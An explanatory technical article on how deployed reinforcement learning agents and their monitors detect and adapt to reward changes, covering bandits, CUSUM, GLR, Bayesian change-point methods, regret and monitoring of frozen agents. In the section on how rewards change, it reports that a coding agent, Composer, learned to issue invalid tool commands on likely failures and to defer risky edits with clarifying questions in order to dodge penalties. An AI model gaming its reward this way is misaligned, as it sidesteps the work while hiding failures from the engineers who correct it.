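# Detecting and adapting to reward changes in deployed reinforcement learning agents

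## What it means for the reward to change while an agent is running

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error rather than from examples of correct answers. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, which returns a number called the reward. The agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to time traffic lights, trade stored electricity, choose what a recommender shows next and train language models. Much of the theory assumes that the rule that determines the rewards stays the same. In practice, the rule often changes because customers' tastes shift, prices move, or the people who run the system decide they want something else. Researchers study how an agent, or the people watching it, can detect these changes and correct the agent's behaviour.

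### Agents, rewards and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, which describes its situation, and chooses an action a. The reward function r(s, a) gives the numerical reward for taking action a in state s, or the average reward if it is partly random. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that both functions depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

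A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward under its policy, and Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first. When a task has no natural end, the sum usually multiplies later rewards by a factor γ, below 1, for each step of delay. An action that earns no immediate reward can still have a high value because it leads to later rewards, so a new reward in a single state can change the value of every state from which the agent can reach it.

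If there is only one state, the dynamics no longer matter and the problem becomes a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The agent chooses among several options, each with its own unknown reward rate, and learns about an option only by choosing it.

### Three kinds of deployed agent

The effect of a reward change depends on whether the agent's policy can still change. An agent with a fixed policy, frozen after training, responds to each state exactly as it did on the first day, whatever the rewards are, and it may not even receive them. Only people or a separate monitoring program can react to the change. Most providers of language models release a new model only every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

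Cursor, which makes a code editor, keeps training Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit, after deploying it. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the best policy shows a suggestion when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects users' responses, updates the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and deploys again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If programmers' tastes change, Tab can adapt, but its behaviour won't reflect the change until the next version is deployed.

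In-context adaptation changes an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. The model's input includes a record of recent actions and the rewards that followed, and its next choice depends on that record. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where θ stands for the weights, o for the current observation and C for the context. They propose testing for adaptation by pairing one observation with two different histories and checking whether the action changes in the direction each history implies. A reward change makes adaptation harder because the context then contains rewards from both before and after the change, and a longer history can make the choice worse.

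### How rewards change

Operators cause the clearest changes, because they can rewrite the reward function quickly. Cursor did so with Composer, a coding agent that also learns from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the training pipeline at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Because invalid commands were never penalised, Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers then counted those examples as negative. They also changed the reward after Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

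An operator's new objective can change which action is right even when users behave as before. Suppose Cursor decided that Tab should show only suggestions with at least a 50% chance of acceptance, and set the reward to 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one. The average reward for showing a suggestion with a 40% chance would fall from 0.15 to −0.10, so Tab should withhold it, even though programmers would be just as likely to accept it as before.

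A change point is a moment when the reward function or the dynamics change. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) studies piecewise-stationary environments, which stay constant between change points and change abruptly at each one.

*PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for learning under partly drifting preferences, describes real preference drift as typically gradual, with a period of rapid change before preferences settle. Its test followed this pattern, changing the preferences of 75% of users over three rounds of training and then holding them fixed for the next seven. Average reward fell sharply for every method through the third round. In another simulation, *PREFER* (2026), which concerns personalised summaries of product reviews, shifted a user's interest from one aspect of a product to another at a constant rate, so that at the halfway point the user cared about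 both equally. The learner's estimate lagged behind because feedback arrived only after each interaction. In both cases the experimenters chose the shape of the drift, so the results show how learners cope with gradual change but not how common it is.

Other reward functions stop applying and later return. Each one that can recur this way is a reward mode. For example, users of a streaming service may want different things on a weekday morning and a Saturday night. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) models this by letting the chance of a positive response depend on the hour and the day. If the agent's state includes the hour and day, one fixed reward function covers the whole week, so the reward function appears to switch only when the agent doesn't observe the time.

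Electricity prices combine all of these patterns. An agent that charges a battery when electricity is cheap and sells when it is expensive earns the difference, so its reward for selling changes with the market price. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists strong seasonality, sudden spikes and changing volatility among the features of electricity prices, and notes that the same trading policy may later face negative prices or a crisis. A change can also be both abrupt and recurring. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces and Reward Functions*, de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026) moved a goal between opposite corners of a grid every 300 episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task), so the same reward functions kept returning, each time suddenly.

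### A running example

A bandit with two options can show most of the difficulties. Option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while option B gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The agent has learned this and now always chooses A. The reward then changes in one of two ways. In case one, A's probability falls to 0.2. In case two, A's probability stays at 0.8 and B's rises to 0.95.

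| | Case one: A falls | Case two: B rises |
|---|---|---|
| A pays, before and after | 0.8, then 0.2 | 0.8 throughout |
| B pays, before and after | 0.4 throughout | 0.4, then 0.95 |
| Average reward the agent sees | drops from 0.8 to 0.2 | stays at 0.8 |
| Loss per step from staying with A | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Loss over 50 steps | 10 | 7.5 |

B is the better choice after the change in both cases, but only in the first do the agent's own rewards drop sharply. In the second they stay the same, so no analysis of them can detect the change. The agent would have to try B again, and if B has not improved, each step spent trying it loses 0.4 in reward.

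### Measuring a late reaction

Detection delay is the time from a change point to the alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, treat the trade-off between the two as the central problem of their field. They define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time to an alarm when no change occurs.

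A crude rule for case one, raising an alarm after three unrewarded choices of A in a row, shows the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. After A's average reward falls to 0.2, such a run takes an average of about 5 steps to appear. While the average reward is still 0.8, a run also appears by chance about once in 155 steps. Requiring five unrewarded choices in a row increases the average time between false alarms to about 3,900 steps and the average delay to about 10. The extra delay is worth accepting because the fall is so large. If A's average reward had fallen only to 0.7, either rule would do badly. The next section covers tests that use the evidence better.

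When a stream contains many changes, false alarms and detection delay need more careful definitions. *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023) counts an alarm as false if no change point lies between it and the previous alarm. It defines delay only for streams with exactly one change, because if a detector misses some changes, it is unclear which change a later alarm corresponds to.

Recovery time runs from the change point until the agent's behaviour is near-optimal again, which may be well after the change is detected. Run and Ding count behaviour as near-optimal when the agent's average performance over a short window reaches a chosen fraction of what the best policy would earn. In case one, staying with A earns half of the best available (0.2 against 0.4), and in case two it earns 84% (0.8 against 0.95). With the threshold at 80%, an agent that never reacts in case two therefore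 has a recovery time of zero, while at 90% it never recovers.

Dynamic regret avoids this threshold by adding up the loss. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, compare the agent with an oracle that picks the best option at every single step:

dynamic regret = sum over steps t of (best average reward at t − average reward of the agent's choice at t)

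An agent that reacts 50 steps late loses 50 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 10 in case one and 50 × (0.95 − 0.8) = 7.5 in case two. (In a full Markov decision process, the loss is the value of the best policy for each episode minus the value of the agent's policy, summed over episodes.) In case one, the agent's total reward over those 50 steps drops by 30, but 20 of that is unavoidable because no action gives 0.8 any more. In case two, the agent has a real loss even though its reward doesn't drop.

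The older measure, regret against the single best option in hindsight, would miss both cases. Suppose the agent runs for 1,000 steps and the change comes in the middle. In case one, always choosing A yields a total reward of 500 and always choosing B yields 400. In case two, the totals are 800 and 675. A is the best single choice in both cases, so an agent that never leaves A has zero regret by the older measure. Its dynamic regret is 100 in case one and 75 in case two.

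Besbes, Gur and Zeevi also show how much changing rewards can increase regret in general. They measure change by adding up the largest movement in any option's average reward at each step, which gives 0.6 in case one and 0.55 in case two. A limit on this total, called the variation budget, allows for one sudden jump or a long, gradual change. If the rewards never change, known methods keep regret to the order of √T over T steps. Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee better than the order of T^(2/3) if the rewards can change in any way that a fixed budget allows. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

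### Noticing, explaining and acting

An agent's performance can improve after a change that it failed to detect. de la Rosa and colleagues also simulated a two-lane road junction, with a learning agent controlling the lights and a detector that monitored only the total reward of each episode. When traffic grew heavier at episode 3,000, the detector raised an alarm and the agent recovered quickly. When traffic eased at episode 8,000, the detector missed the change because the new rewards fell within the range of earlier ones. Performance still improved, as it did for an ordinary learner with no detector, because light traffic is easier to manage. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the agent had found the best policy for light traffic.

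The reward function, which penalised long queues and wasted green time, also stayed the same at both points. The experimenters changed the rate at which cars arrived, which is part of the dynamics. The alarm at episode 3,000 correctly signalled a change but gave no information about its cause.

Some systems detect whether the rewards or the transitions between states have changed but don't use that information. The DARLING algorithm of Gerogiannis and colleagues runs separate tests on rewards and transitions, but an alarm from either makes the learner discard what it has learned and start again. This can be enough to keep regret low. In their experiments, DARLING earned more reward than every rival method under abrupt change and performed well under gradual drift.

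Misattribution, which is assigning a change in observed reward to the wrong cause, can lose an agent more reward than reacting slowly. Suppose the observed rewards from A drop from 0.8 to 0.2 only because a faulty counter misses three of every four rewards. A still yields 0.8 a step, so an agent that trusts the counter and moves to B loses 0.4 a step. Over 50 steps it loses 20, twice what it would lose by reacting 50 steps late to a real drop. The agent cannot rule out misattribution from A's observed rewards alone.

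Even after correctly identifying what changed, an agent needs a response that suits the change. If only A's reward has fallen, the old estimate for B is still valid and the agent can switch to B at once. Restarting would discard both estimates, and rebuilding them by trying each option 10 times would add about 2 to the agent's regret. If the agent's policy is fixed, a prompt alarm and a correct diagnosis don't help by themselves, because the agent keeps choosing A and losing 0.2 a step until somebody replaces the policy.

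## Deciding that the reward has changed

An agent that always chooses A produces a sequence of ones (rewards) and zeros (failures), which a detector uses to test whether A is still rewarded with probability 0.8. The rule from the previous section, an alarm after five failures in a row, averages about 3,900 steps between false alarms, or two or three false alarms in 10,000 steps. It also discards evidence, because a single reward resets its count to zero. Four failures, one reward and four more failures don't trigger it, although the chance of at least eight failures in nine choices is only about 1 in 50,000 when A's reward probability is 0.8.

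### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps that evidence. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It first measures how strongly each observation favours a change over no change. If f₀(x) is the probability of observation x before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards, the log-likelihood ratio is

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

with natural logarithms. For a fall from 0.8 to 0.2, an unrewarded choice scores log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and a rewarded one scores −1.39. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the sum of the scores is the log-likelihood ratio for all the observations together, provided they are independent.

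Before the change this sum falls by 0.83 a step on average, and afterwards it rises at the same speed. A plain running total would be useless after a long quiet period: after 1,000 normal steps it would stand near −830 and need about 1,000 more to climb back. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the total drop below zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), starting from W₀ = 0

Xie and colleagues show that this gives the same number as trying every possible change point and keeping the one that best fits the data.

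An alarm follows when W reaches a threshold h. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, apply two classical results about h to reinforcement learning. Setting h = |log α| keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, and the average delay in the worst case is then approximately

delay ≈ |log α| / KL(f₁‖f₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average score of an observation drawn after the change. It measures how much evidence each new observation supplies. If the old and new reward distributions are nearly the same, each observation supplies little evidence and the delay is long.

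With α = 0.001, h is 6.9. For the fall to 0.2, KL is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83, so detection takes about 8 observations. For a fall to 0.7, KL is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) = 0.028, so detection takes about 245 observations.

For the large fall, CUSUM reduces to counting. Every score is plus or minus 1.39, and five times 1.39 just exceeds the threshold of 6.9. The detector therefore adds one for each failure, subtracts one for each reward without going below zero, and raises an alarm at five. The table compares the exact averages for this counter with those for the naive rule. The delays assume the worst case, in which the counter is at zero when the reward changes.

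| Rule | Steps between false alarms | Delay, A falls to 0.2 | Delay, A falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five failures in a row | 3,905 | 10.3 | 586 |
| Counter reaches 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 | 286 |
| Counter reaches 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 | 687 |

With its threshold at six, the counter reacts to the large fall sooner than the naive rule and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. There are theoretical reasons why it is hard to improve on. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden framed the problem in 1971 as minimising the worst-case delay under a limit on false alarms. He proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as that limit tightens. Later work, which Xie and colleagues summarise, showed that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate.

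Those results assume that the designer knows both f₀ and f₁. The last column of the table shows the delay when f₁ is wrong. When A's reward probability falls only to 0.7, failures are still rarer than rewards, so a counter built for a fall to 0.2 keeps drifting towards zero and reaches its threshold only by chance. Raising the threshold h from five to six adds 1.7 steps to the delay for the large fall but 401 steps for the small one. With a CUSUM built for the small fall, the same increase would add only about 49 steps.

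### Choosing a threshold

Raising h makes false alarms exponentially rarer, while the delay in detecting the expected change grows only in proportion to h. In the example, each extra count makes false alarms about four times rarer. Whether that justifies the longer delay depends on what an alarm triggers.

Suppose that after each alarm the agent restarts and tries both options 10 times. It then loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 in reward for each false alarm, and 0.2 for each step of delay after a real fall to 0.2. Over 10,000 steps with no change, the agent loses about 18 to false alarms if the counter's threshold is five and about 4 if it is six. With the higher threshold, it loses an extra 0.33 at each real change, but that threshold is still the better choice unless such changes come more often than about once every 250 steps.

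After the small fall, A's reward of 0.7 is still higher than B's 0.4, so an agent that misses the change loses nothing. An agent that detects it and restarts loses 10 × 0.3 = 3. An agent that reacts to every statistically real change can therefore earn less reward than one that ignores the harmless ones.

Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, use a version of CUSUM with an explicit tolerance. It needs no probability model, only the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the rewards, which they estimate once the agent's learning has settled. To detect a fall, it computes

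W_n = min(0, W_{n−1} + R_n − μ₀ + ησ₀)

where R_n is the latest reward, and raises an alarm when W drops far enough below zero. The designer chooses η, which sets how large a fall to tolerate. For A, μ₀ is 0.8 and σ₀ is 0.4. Setting η = 1 allows a fall of 0.4, so W drifts downward only if A pays less than 0.4, which is exactly when B becomes the better choice. A fall to 0.7 would then trigger an alarm only by chance. This works only while the agent's estimate of B is still correct.

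### When the new reward rate is unknown

Usually nobody knows what A will pay after a change. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the new rate from the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, use a version that estimates the old rate as well. After n observations it considers every place s at which the stream might divide into "before" and "after", and computes

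GLR(n) = the largest value, over all s, of s × kl(m₁, m) + (n − s) × kl(m₂, m)

Here m₁ is the average of the first s rewards, m₂ is the average of the rest, and m is the average of all of them. The function kl(x, y) is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means x and y. The value is large when two separate averages fit the data much better than one.

The designer supplies the range of the rewards and δ, a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm while nothing changes. This is stricter than CUSUM's α, which limits how often false alarms occur. The test doesn't need the old rate, the new rate or the smallest change worth detecting. Its threshold has to grow with n because a longer stream has more points where random variation can look like a change. Besson and colleagues prove the false-alarm guarantee for one threshold but recommend a lower one in practice,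 log(n^{3/2}/δ), because their simulations suggest that the proven threshold is too cautious.

Suppose the agent has chosen A 200 times at a reward rate of 0.8, and the rate then falls to 0.2. With δ = 0.001 and data that match the averages exactly, GLR crosses the practical threshold after about 21 more observations, compared with about 8 for a CUSUM with the correct f₀ and f₁. If the rate falls only to 0.7, GLR never crosses the threshold, because 200 earlier observations can't raise it above about 5 and the threshold is already near 15. With 1,000 earlier observations, it would cross after about 2,700 more steps.

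The early data matter so much because the detector uses them to estimate the normal reward distribution. In *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) measured how detection time depends on knowing the distributions before and after a change. They ran 200,000 simulated trials in which the mean of normally distributed data shifted from 0 to 1, and compared a CUSUM test that used both distributions, a GLR test that used only the old one, and a GLR test that used neither. Losing the old distribution delayed detection more than losing the new one did. A deployed agent is therefore fairly well placed to detect a change after a long record of stable rewards, but poorly placed just after a restart.

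Huang and Veeravalli also prove that, with enough data from before the change, the delay that GLR rarely exceeds grows only logarithmically with the total running time T. Their bound is far above the typical delay. For the fall to 0.2, with T = 10,000 and both error probabilities set to 0.001, it requires about 900 observations before the change and guarantees an alarm within about 900 after it. For the fall to 0.7, it requires about 32,000 observations before the change, more than the whole run contains. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) extends the guarantee to noise whose distribution varies from step to step, as long as the noise stays independent. The next section covers correlated rewards.

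The generalized Shiryaev–Roberts (GSR) test is closely related to GLR and takes the same inputs, but it combines the scores of all the dividing points instead of keeping only the best one. It converts each score from a logarithm back to a ratio and adds the ratios, so several moderately plausible change points can together trigger an alarm. To compensate, its threshold is higher by log n on the logarithmic scale. Huang and Veeravalli prove guarantees of the same order for both tests.

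GLR and GSR both take a lot of computation because they re-examine every dividing point at each step, whereas CUSUM only updates a single number. The work therefore grows with the length of the record. Besson and colleagues found that checking only some of the points had a negligible effect on regret. Huang and Veeravalli considered only about the latest 700 points when they simulated GLR, but this shortcut doesn't work for GSR, which they didn't simulate.

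### Estimating the time since the last change

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last change. The designer supplies a type of distribution for the data, a prior belief about its parameters, and a hazard rate, which is the probability of a change at each step. If changes are equally likely at every step and come every λ steps on average, the hazard rate is 1/λ.

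At each step, the algorithm computes the probability of the new observation for every run length r, using only the data from the last r steps. It multiplies this by the current probability of r. It adds a share of 1 − 1/λ of the result to run length r + 1, meaning that the run continues, and the remaining 1/λ to run length zero, meaning that a new run begins. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the data for a run length predict the new observations badly, that run length loses probability to shorter ones.

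Suppose A has produced a reward 80 times in 100 choices, the algorithm assigns zero probability to any change so far, and the prior treats every reward rate as equally likely. A then fails five times in a row. These failures have a probability of about 0.0005 given the full record of 100 choices, but 1/6 if a new run began just before them. The probability that a change occurred during those five steps rises to about 63% with λ = 250, but only to about 4% with λ = 10,000. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ as the setting that controls sensitivity for this reason, and a designer who has never seen the reward change has little basis for choosing it. The designer must also decide how high the probability should be before the agent acts.

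The number of possible run lengths grows with the data. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding run lengths in the tail of the distribution when their total probability is below a limit such as 0.0001. This keeps the average work per step roughly constant.

*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) uses this approach to decide when to restart a learner. Its detector keeps one forecaster for every possible starting point since the last restart, and each forecaster predicts the next observation from the frequencies it has counted since it started. The detector signals a change as soon as any later forecaster has a greater weight than the one that started at the last restart. The paper's algorithm, R-BOCPD-UCRL2, attaches a detector to every pair of state and action. When any detector signals a change, the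 algorithm erases all the counts of UCRL2, a standard learner that plans using the most favourable model its data allow.

In simulations with up to 16 states and 20 actions, R-BOCPD-UCRL2 collected nearly as much reward as a version of UCRL2 that restarted exactly at the true change points. However, the published algorithm feeds its detectors the sequence of states but not the rewards, so they get no direct evidence of a change in the reward function if the dynamics stay the same. In the two-option example, which has only one state, their input would never vary. An earlier version of the detector, built for 0-or-1 data, would suit A's rewards.

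### Gradual drift

All these tests assume a sudden change. Suppose instead that A's rate falls by 0.001 a step from 0.8. The CUSUM counter built for a fall to 0.2 starts to climb only after 300 steps, when A's rate falls below 0.5 and failures begin to outnumber rewards. B becomes the better choice 100 steps later, so the slow reaction does little harm in this case.

GLR and GSR compare averages, so they raise an alarm once the accumulated difference is large enough. A test that restarts after each alarm may raise several during one long decline. The Bayesian method assumes a constant rate within each run, so it has to approximate a gradual change as a series of short runs, each with little data. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that their detector is better at detecting large changes.

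In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested detection under drift. Their method, DAL, combines an ordinary bandit learner with a change detector and restarts the learner at each alarm. They made the hidden parameters of the reward drift randomly and compared DAL, with GLR as its detector, to WeightUCB, a learner that gives recent rewards more weight. They also gave WeightUCB the true amount of variation in each run, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

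At the slowest drift, WeightUCB had 3.4 times DAL's regret in a problem with 0-or-1 rewards and 7.3 times in another. When the drift was fast, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three problems and came within 3–4% of it in the third. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that slow drift is hard to distinguish from noise over a short period, so DAL's ordinary learner works well until enough change has built up to trigger a restart. Under fast drift, they suggest, the learner's estimates go out of date before the detector has enough evidence. Their theorem for abrupt changes doesn't cover drift.

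### The cost of repeated changes

Besson and colleagues combined GLR with a bandit learner and bounded its regret when the rewards change several times. For K options and S change points over T steps, the bound is of the order of

√(K × S × T × log T) / Δ²

where Δ is the size of the smallest change. Four times as many changes double the bound. The learner doesn't need S in advance, and if Δ is treated as a constant, no method can improve on this order by more than a factor of √(log T). Part of the cost comes from checking options that the agent has stopped choosing, which a later section covers.

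The proof requires enough time between changes for the test to detect each one. Ignoring constants, changes of 0.6 in a two-option problem with 10,000 steps would have to be about 1,200 steps apart. If a change comes sooner, the detector may miss the one before it, which can make the new change harder to detect. Suppose A yields 0.4 for 40 steps and then 0.8 for 40 steps, and GLR misses the rise. The record for A now averages 0.6, so when A falls to 0.2, the drop appears to be 0.4 instead of 0.6. The number of observations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the apparent change, so detection takes more than twice as long. The detector is then more likely to miss the fall too, which would contaminate the record further.

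*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) uses the term endogenous confounding for the way a learner's missed detections corrupt the data it uses later. The paper shows that standard methods can fail badly as a result, and it analyses the problem without assuming any minimum size or spacing of changes. In its model, the learner observes a noisy number at every step and estimates the current mean. The learner's regret is the sum of the squared errors in these estimates.

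Their algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM (ATC), estimates the mean by averaging all observations since its last restart. Like GLR, it compares the averages on either side of every possible dividing point, and it restarts when the largest scaled difference crosses a threshold that rises slowly with time. It needs a bound on the noise but neither T nor S. ATC is designed to leave changes that stay below the threshold undetected. Gafni and colleagues prove that as long as ATC raises no alarm, old data can weaken the evidence for the next change by only a logarithmic amount, because a missed change that weakened it more would already have triggered an alarm.

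The resulting regret is at most on the order of σ²(S + 1) log T, where σ² measures the noise, plus a term proportional to S. No algorithm can guarantee better than the order of σ²(S + 1) log(T/(S + 1)), so ATC is close to the best possible. The size of the changes has little effect on the main term because detecting a shift of size Δ takes about σ² log T / Δ² observations, and each step until then adds Δ² to the squared error, for a total of about σ² log T.

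The same calculation gives a different answer for a bandit agent, which loses reward in proportion to the gap. If the agent loses Δ at each step before detection, the loss is about σ² log T / Δ. This loss grows as the shift gets smaller, until the shift is too small to matter before the next change. Ignoring σ and logarithms, the worst shift in a stretch of T/S steps is around √(S/T) and causes a loss of about √(T/S). Over S stretches the total is √(S × T), which has the same dependence on S and T as the bound of Besson and colleagues. Gafni and colleagues report a lower bound of the same order when they measure absolute instead of squared error.

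In one simulation with five changes in 1,200 steps, ATC missed the second and third but still detected a later one near step 900. On records of processor use at Amazon Web Services, it had lower regret than methods that used a sliding window or gave recent data more weight. Neither test involved choosing actions, and ATC received an observation of the tracked quantity at every step.

The DAL experiments do include the choice of actions. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran them for 50,000 steps with an average of about 9, 76 or 660 changes and no minimum spacing between changes. DAL's advantage was largest when changes were rare. With 660 changes, or about one every 76 steps, its detectors missed more of them and the advantage shrank, but DAL still had lower regret than the other methods.

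## Monitoring the rewards of an agent that no longer learns

When an agent's policy is frozen, a monitor can only warn the operators, who may retrain the agent, take over manually or shut it down. In one respect, a frozen agent is easier to monitor than a learning one, because its own learning can't change its rewards. However, CUSUM and the other tests in the previous section generally assume that rewards are independent and follow one distribution until a change point. Rewards within an episode often violate both assumptions.

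### Why standard tests misfire

Suppose A still gives a reward 80% of the time, but its failures come in clusters. After a failure, the next choice also fails with probability 0.6, and after a reward it fails with probability 0.1. The overall reward rate never changes, but the CUSUM counter with a threshold of five now raises a false alarm after about 85 steps on average, compared with 2,265 when rewards are independent. A higher threshold would make false alarms rare again but would also delay the detection of real changes.

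Correlations can last much longer than this. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) uses 10,000 recorded episodes of a trained agent in HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-dimensional animal runs as fast as it can for 1,000 steps. Rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated, and the noise level kept changing during the episode. A test that assumes a constant average and noise level can raise an alarm during an ordinary part of such an episode.

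A common remedy is to sum each episode's rewards and treat the total as one observation. These totals are independent if each episode starts afresh. But the monitor then has to wait for the episode to end, and noise in the rewards from the most variable steps can hide a small drop in the rewards from all the others.

### Weighting each step by its noise

Greenberg and Mannor's method keeps the time steps separate. Before deployment, the operators record reference episodes of the frozen agent and use them to estimate the average reward at each of the T steps and the T × T covariance matrix Σ₀. The matrix's diagonal contains the variance at each step, and its other entries measure how strongly the rewards at two steps rise and fall together. For HalfCheetah the full matrix would have about 500,000 distinct entries, so Greenberg and Mannor averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which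 left 40 blocks and 820 distinct entries.

The monitor computes a weighted sum of the new rewards and raises an alarm if the sum falls below a threshold. The weight of each step is the sum of its row in Σ₀⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the steps are uncorrelated, the weight is one divided by the step's variance. The sum can stop partway through an episode, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the episode ends.

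For example, an episode might have two steps with uncorrelated rewards, whose standard deviations are 1 and 10. The variances are 1 and 100, so the weights are 1 and 0.01. A change then lowers the average reward at each step by 1.

| | Plain total | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fall per episode | 2 | 1.01 |
| Standard deviation per episode | 10.05 | 1.005 |
| Fall divided by standard deviation | 0.2 | 1.0 |
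| Episodes needed for a 95% chance of detection | 274 | 11 |

The last row is for a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and normally distributed rewards. Including the second step in the plain total doubles the fall but makes the noise ten times larger. The weighted sum gives that step almost no weight.

Correlation between the steps can further reduce the number of episodes the weighted test needs. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 1.27 and −0.05. An unusually high second reward suggests that noise also raised the first, so subtracting a little of the second cancels some of that noise. The weighted test then needs 9 episodes, compared with 301 for the plain total.

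Greenberg and Mannor give a general formula for the gain:

G² = (sum of all entries of Σ₀) × (sum of all entries of Σ₀⁻¹) / T²

In the uncorrelated example this is 101 × 1.01 / 4 = 25.5, so the plain total needs 25.5 times as many episodes. G² is never below 1. If the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the fall than the weighted test. If the rewards aren't normally distributed, the weighted test is still at least as good as the plain average when it uses many episodes.

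Many changes affect only part of an episode. For these, Greenberg and Mannor propose a second test. It subtracts the reference averages from the rewards, multiplies the result by Σ₀⁻¹ and adds up only the lowest values (the lowest 90% in their experiments).

### Setting the threshold

The thresholds come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a statistic varies by resampling recorded data. For a single test, the bootstrap repeatedly draws whole episodes at random from the reference set to form artificial samples, and computes the weighted sum for each sample. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these sums fall below. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them.

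A monitor that tests continually needs a stricter threshold than one that tests once. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested 40 times per episode, each time using both a short window of about 5 recent episodes and a long one of about 50. That makes 4,000 tests over 50 episodes, so a 5% false-alarm rate per test would produce about 200 false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 4,000 would make the threshold too strict, because neighbouring tests share most of their data.

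A method called BFAR simulates whole monitoring runs from resampled reference episodes. Each test in a run produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least that low if nothing has changed. BFAR records the smallest p-value in each run and sets the alarm threshold so that only 5% of these minimums fall below it. An unchanged agent then has about a 5% chance of triggering any alarm in 50 episodes. The calculation took about 30 minutes per environment and test statistic on one processor core, and operators need to run it only once.

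BFAR depends on the episodes being independent. If rewards are always lower at weekends, several poor episodes will come in a row, but random resampling will scatter them. The simulated runs will then vary too little, and the monitor may raise a false alarm on a normal weekend.

### Results in three simulations

Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent in each of three environments, froze it and then altered the environment.

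| Environment | Task | Reference episodes | Episodes per test run | Alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pole upright | 3,000 | 30 | Action cost, noise in actions, pole length, mass |
| HalfCheetah | Run fast | 10,000 | 50 | Action cost, mass, gravity |
| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 5,000 | 30 | Action cost, leg size |

The action cost is a penalty for using force, so raising it changes the reward function. The other alterations change the dynamics. The test can detect either kind of change but does not show which one occurred.

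They compared their tests with the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, a standard method for detecting any shift in a set of averages. They set every threshold with BFAR and made 100 runs for each alteration. With no alteration, false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per run. When the action cost rose, the covariance-based tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes, while the other three often missed it. In Pendulum, the plain mean missed the change even when the action cost tripled.

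In HalfCheetah, the short window quickly detected a 30% rise in action cost, but detecting a 10% rise required the long one. The later parts of an episode are the noisiest, so the standard tests sometimes detected more changes from the first 100 steps of an episode than from ten complete episodes.

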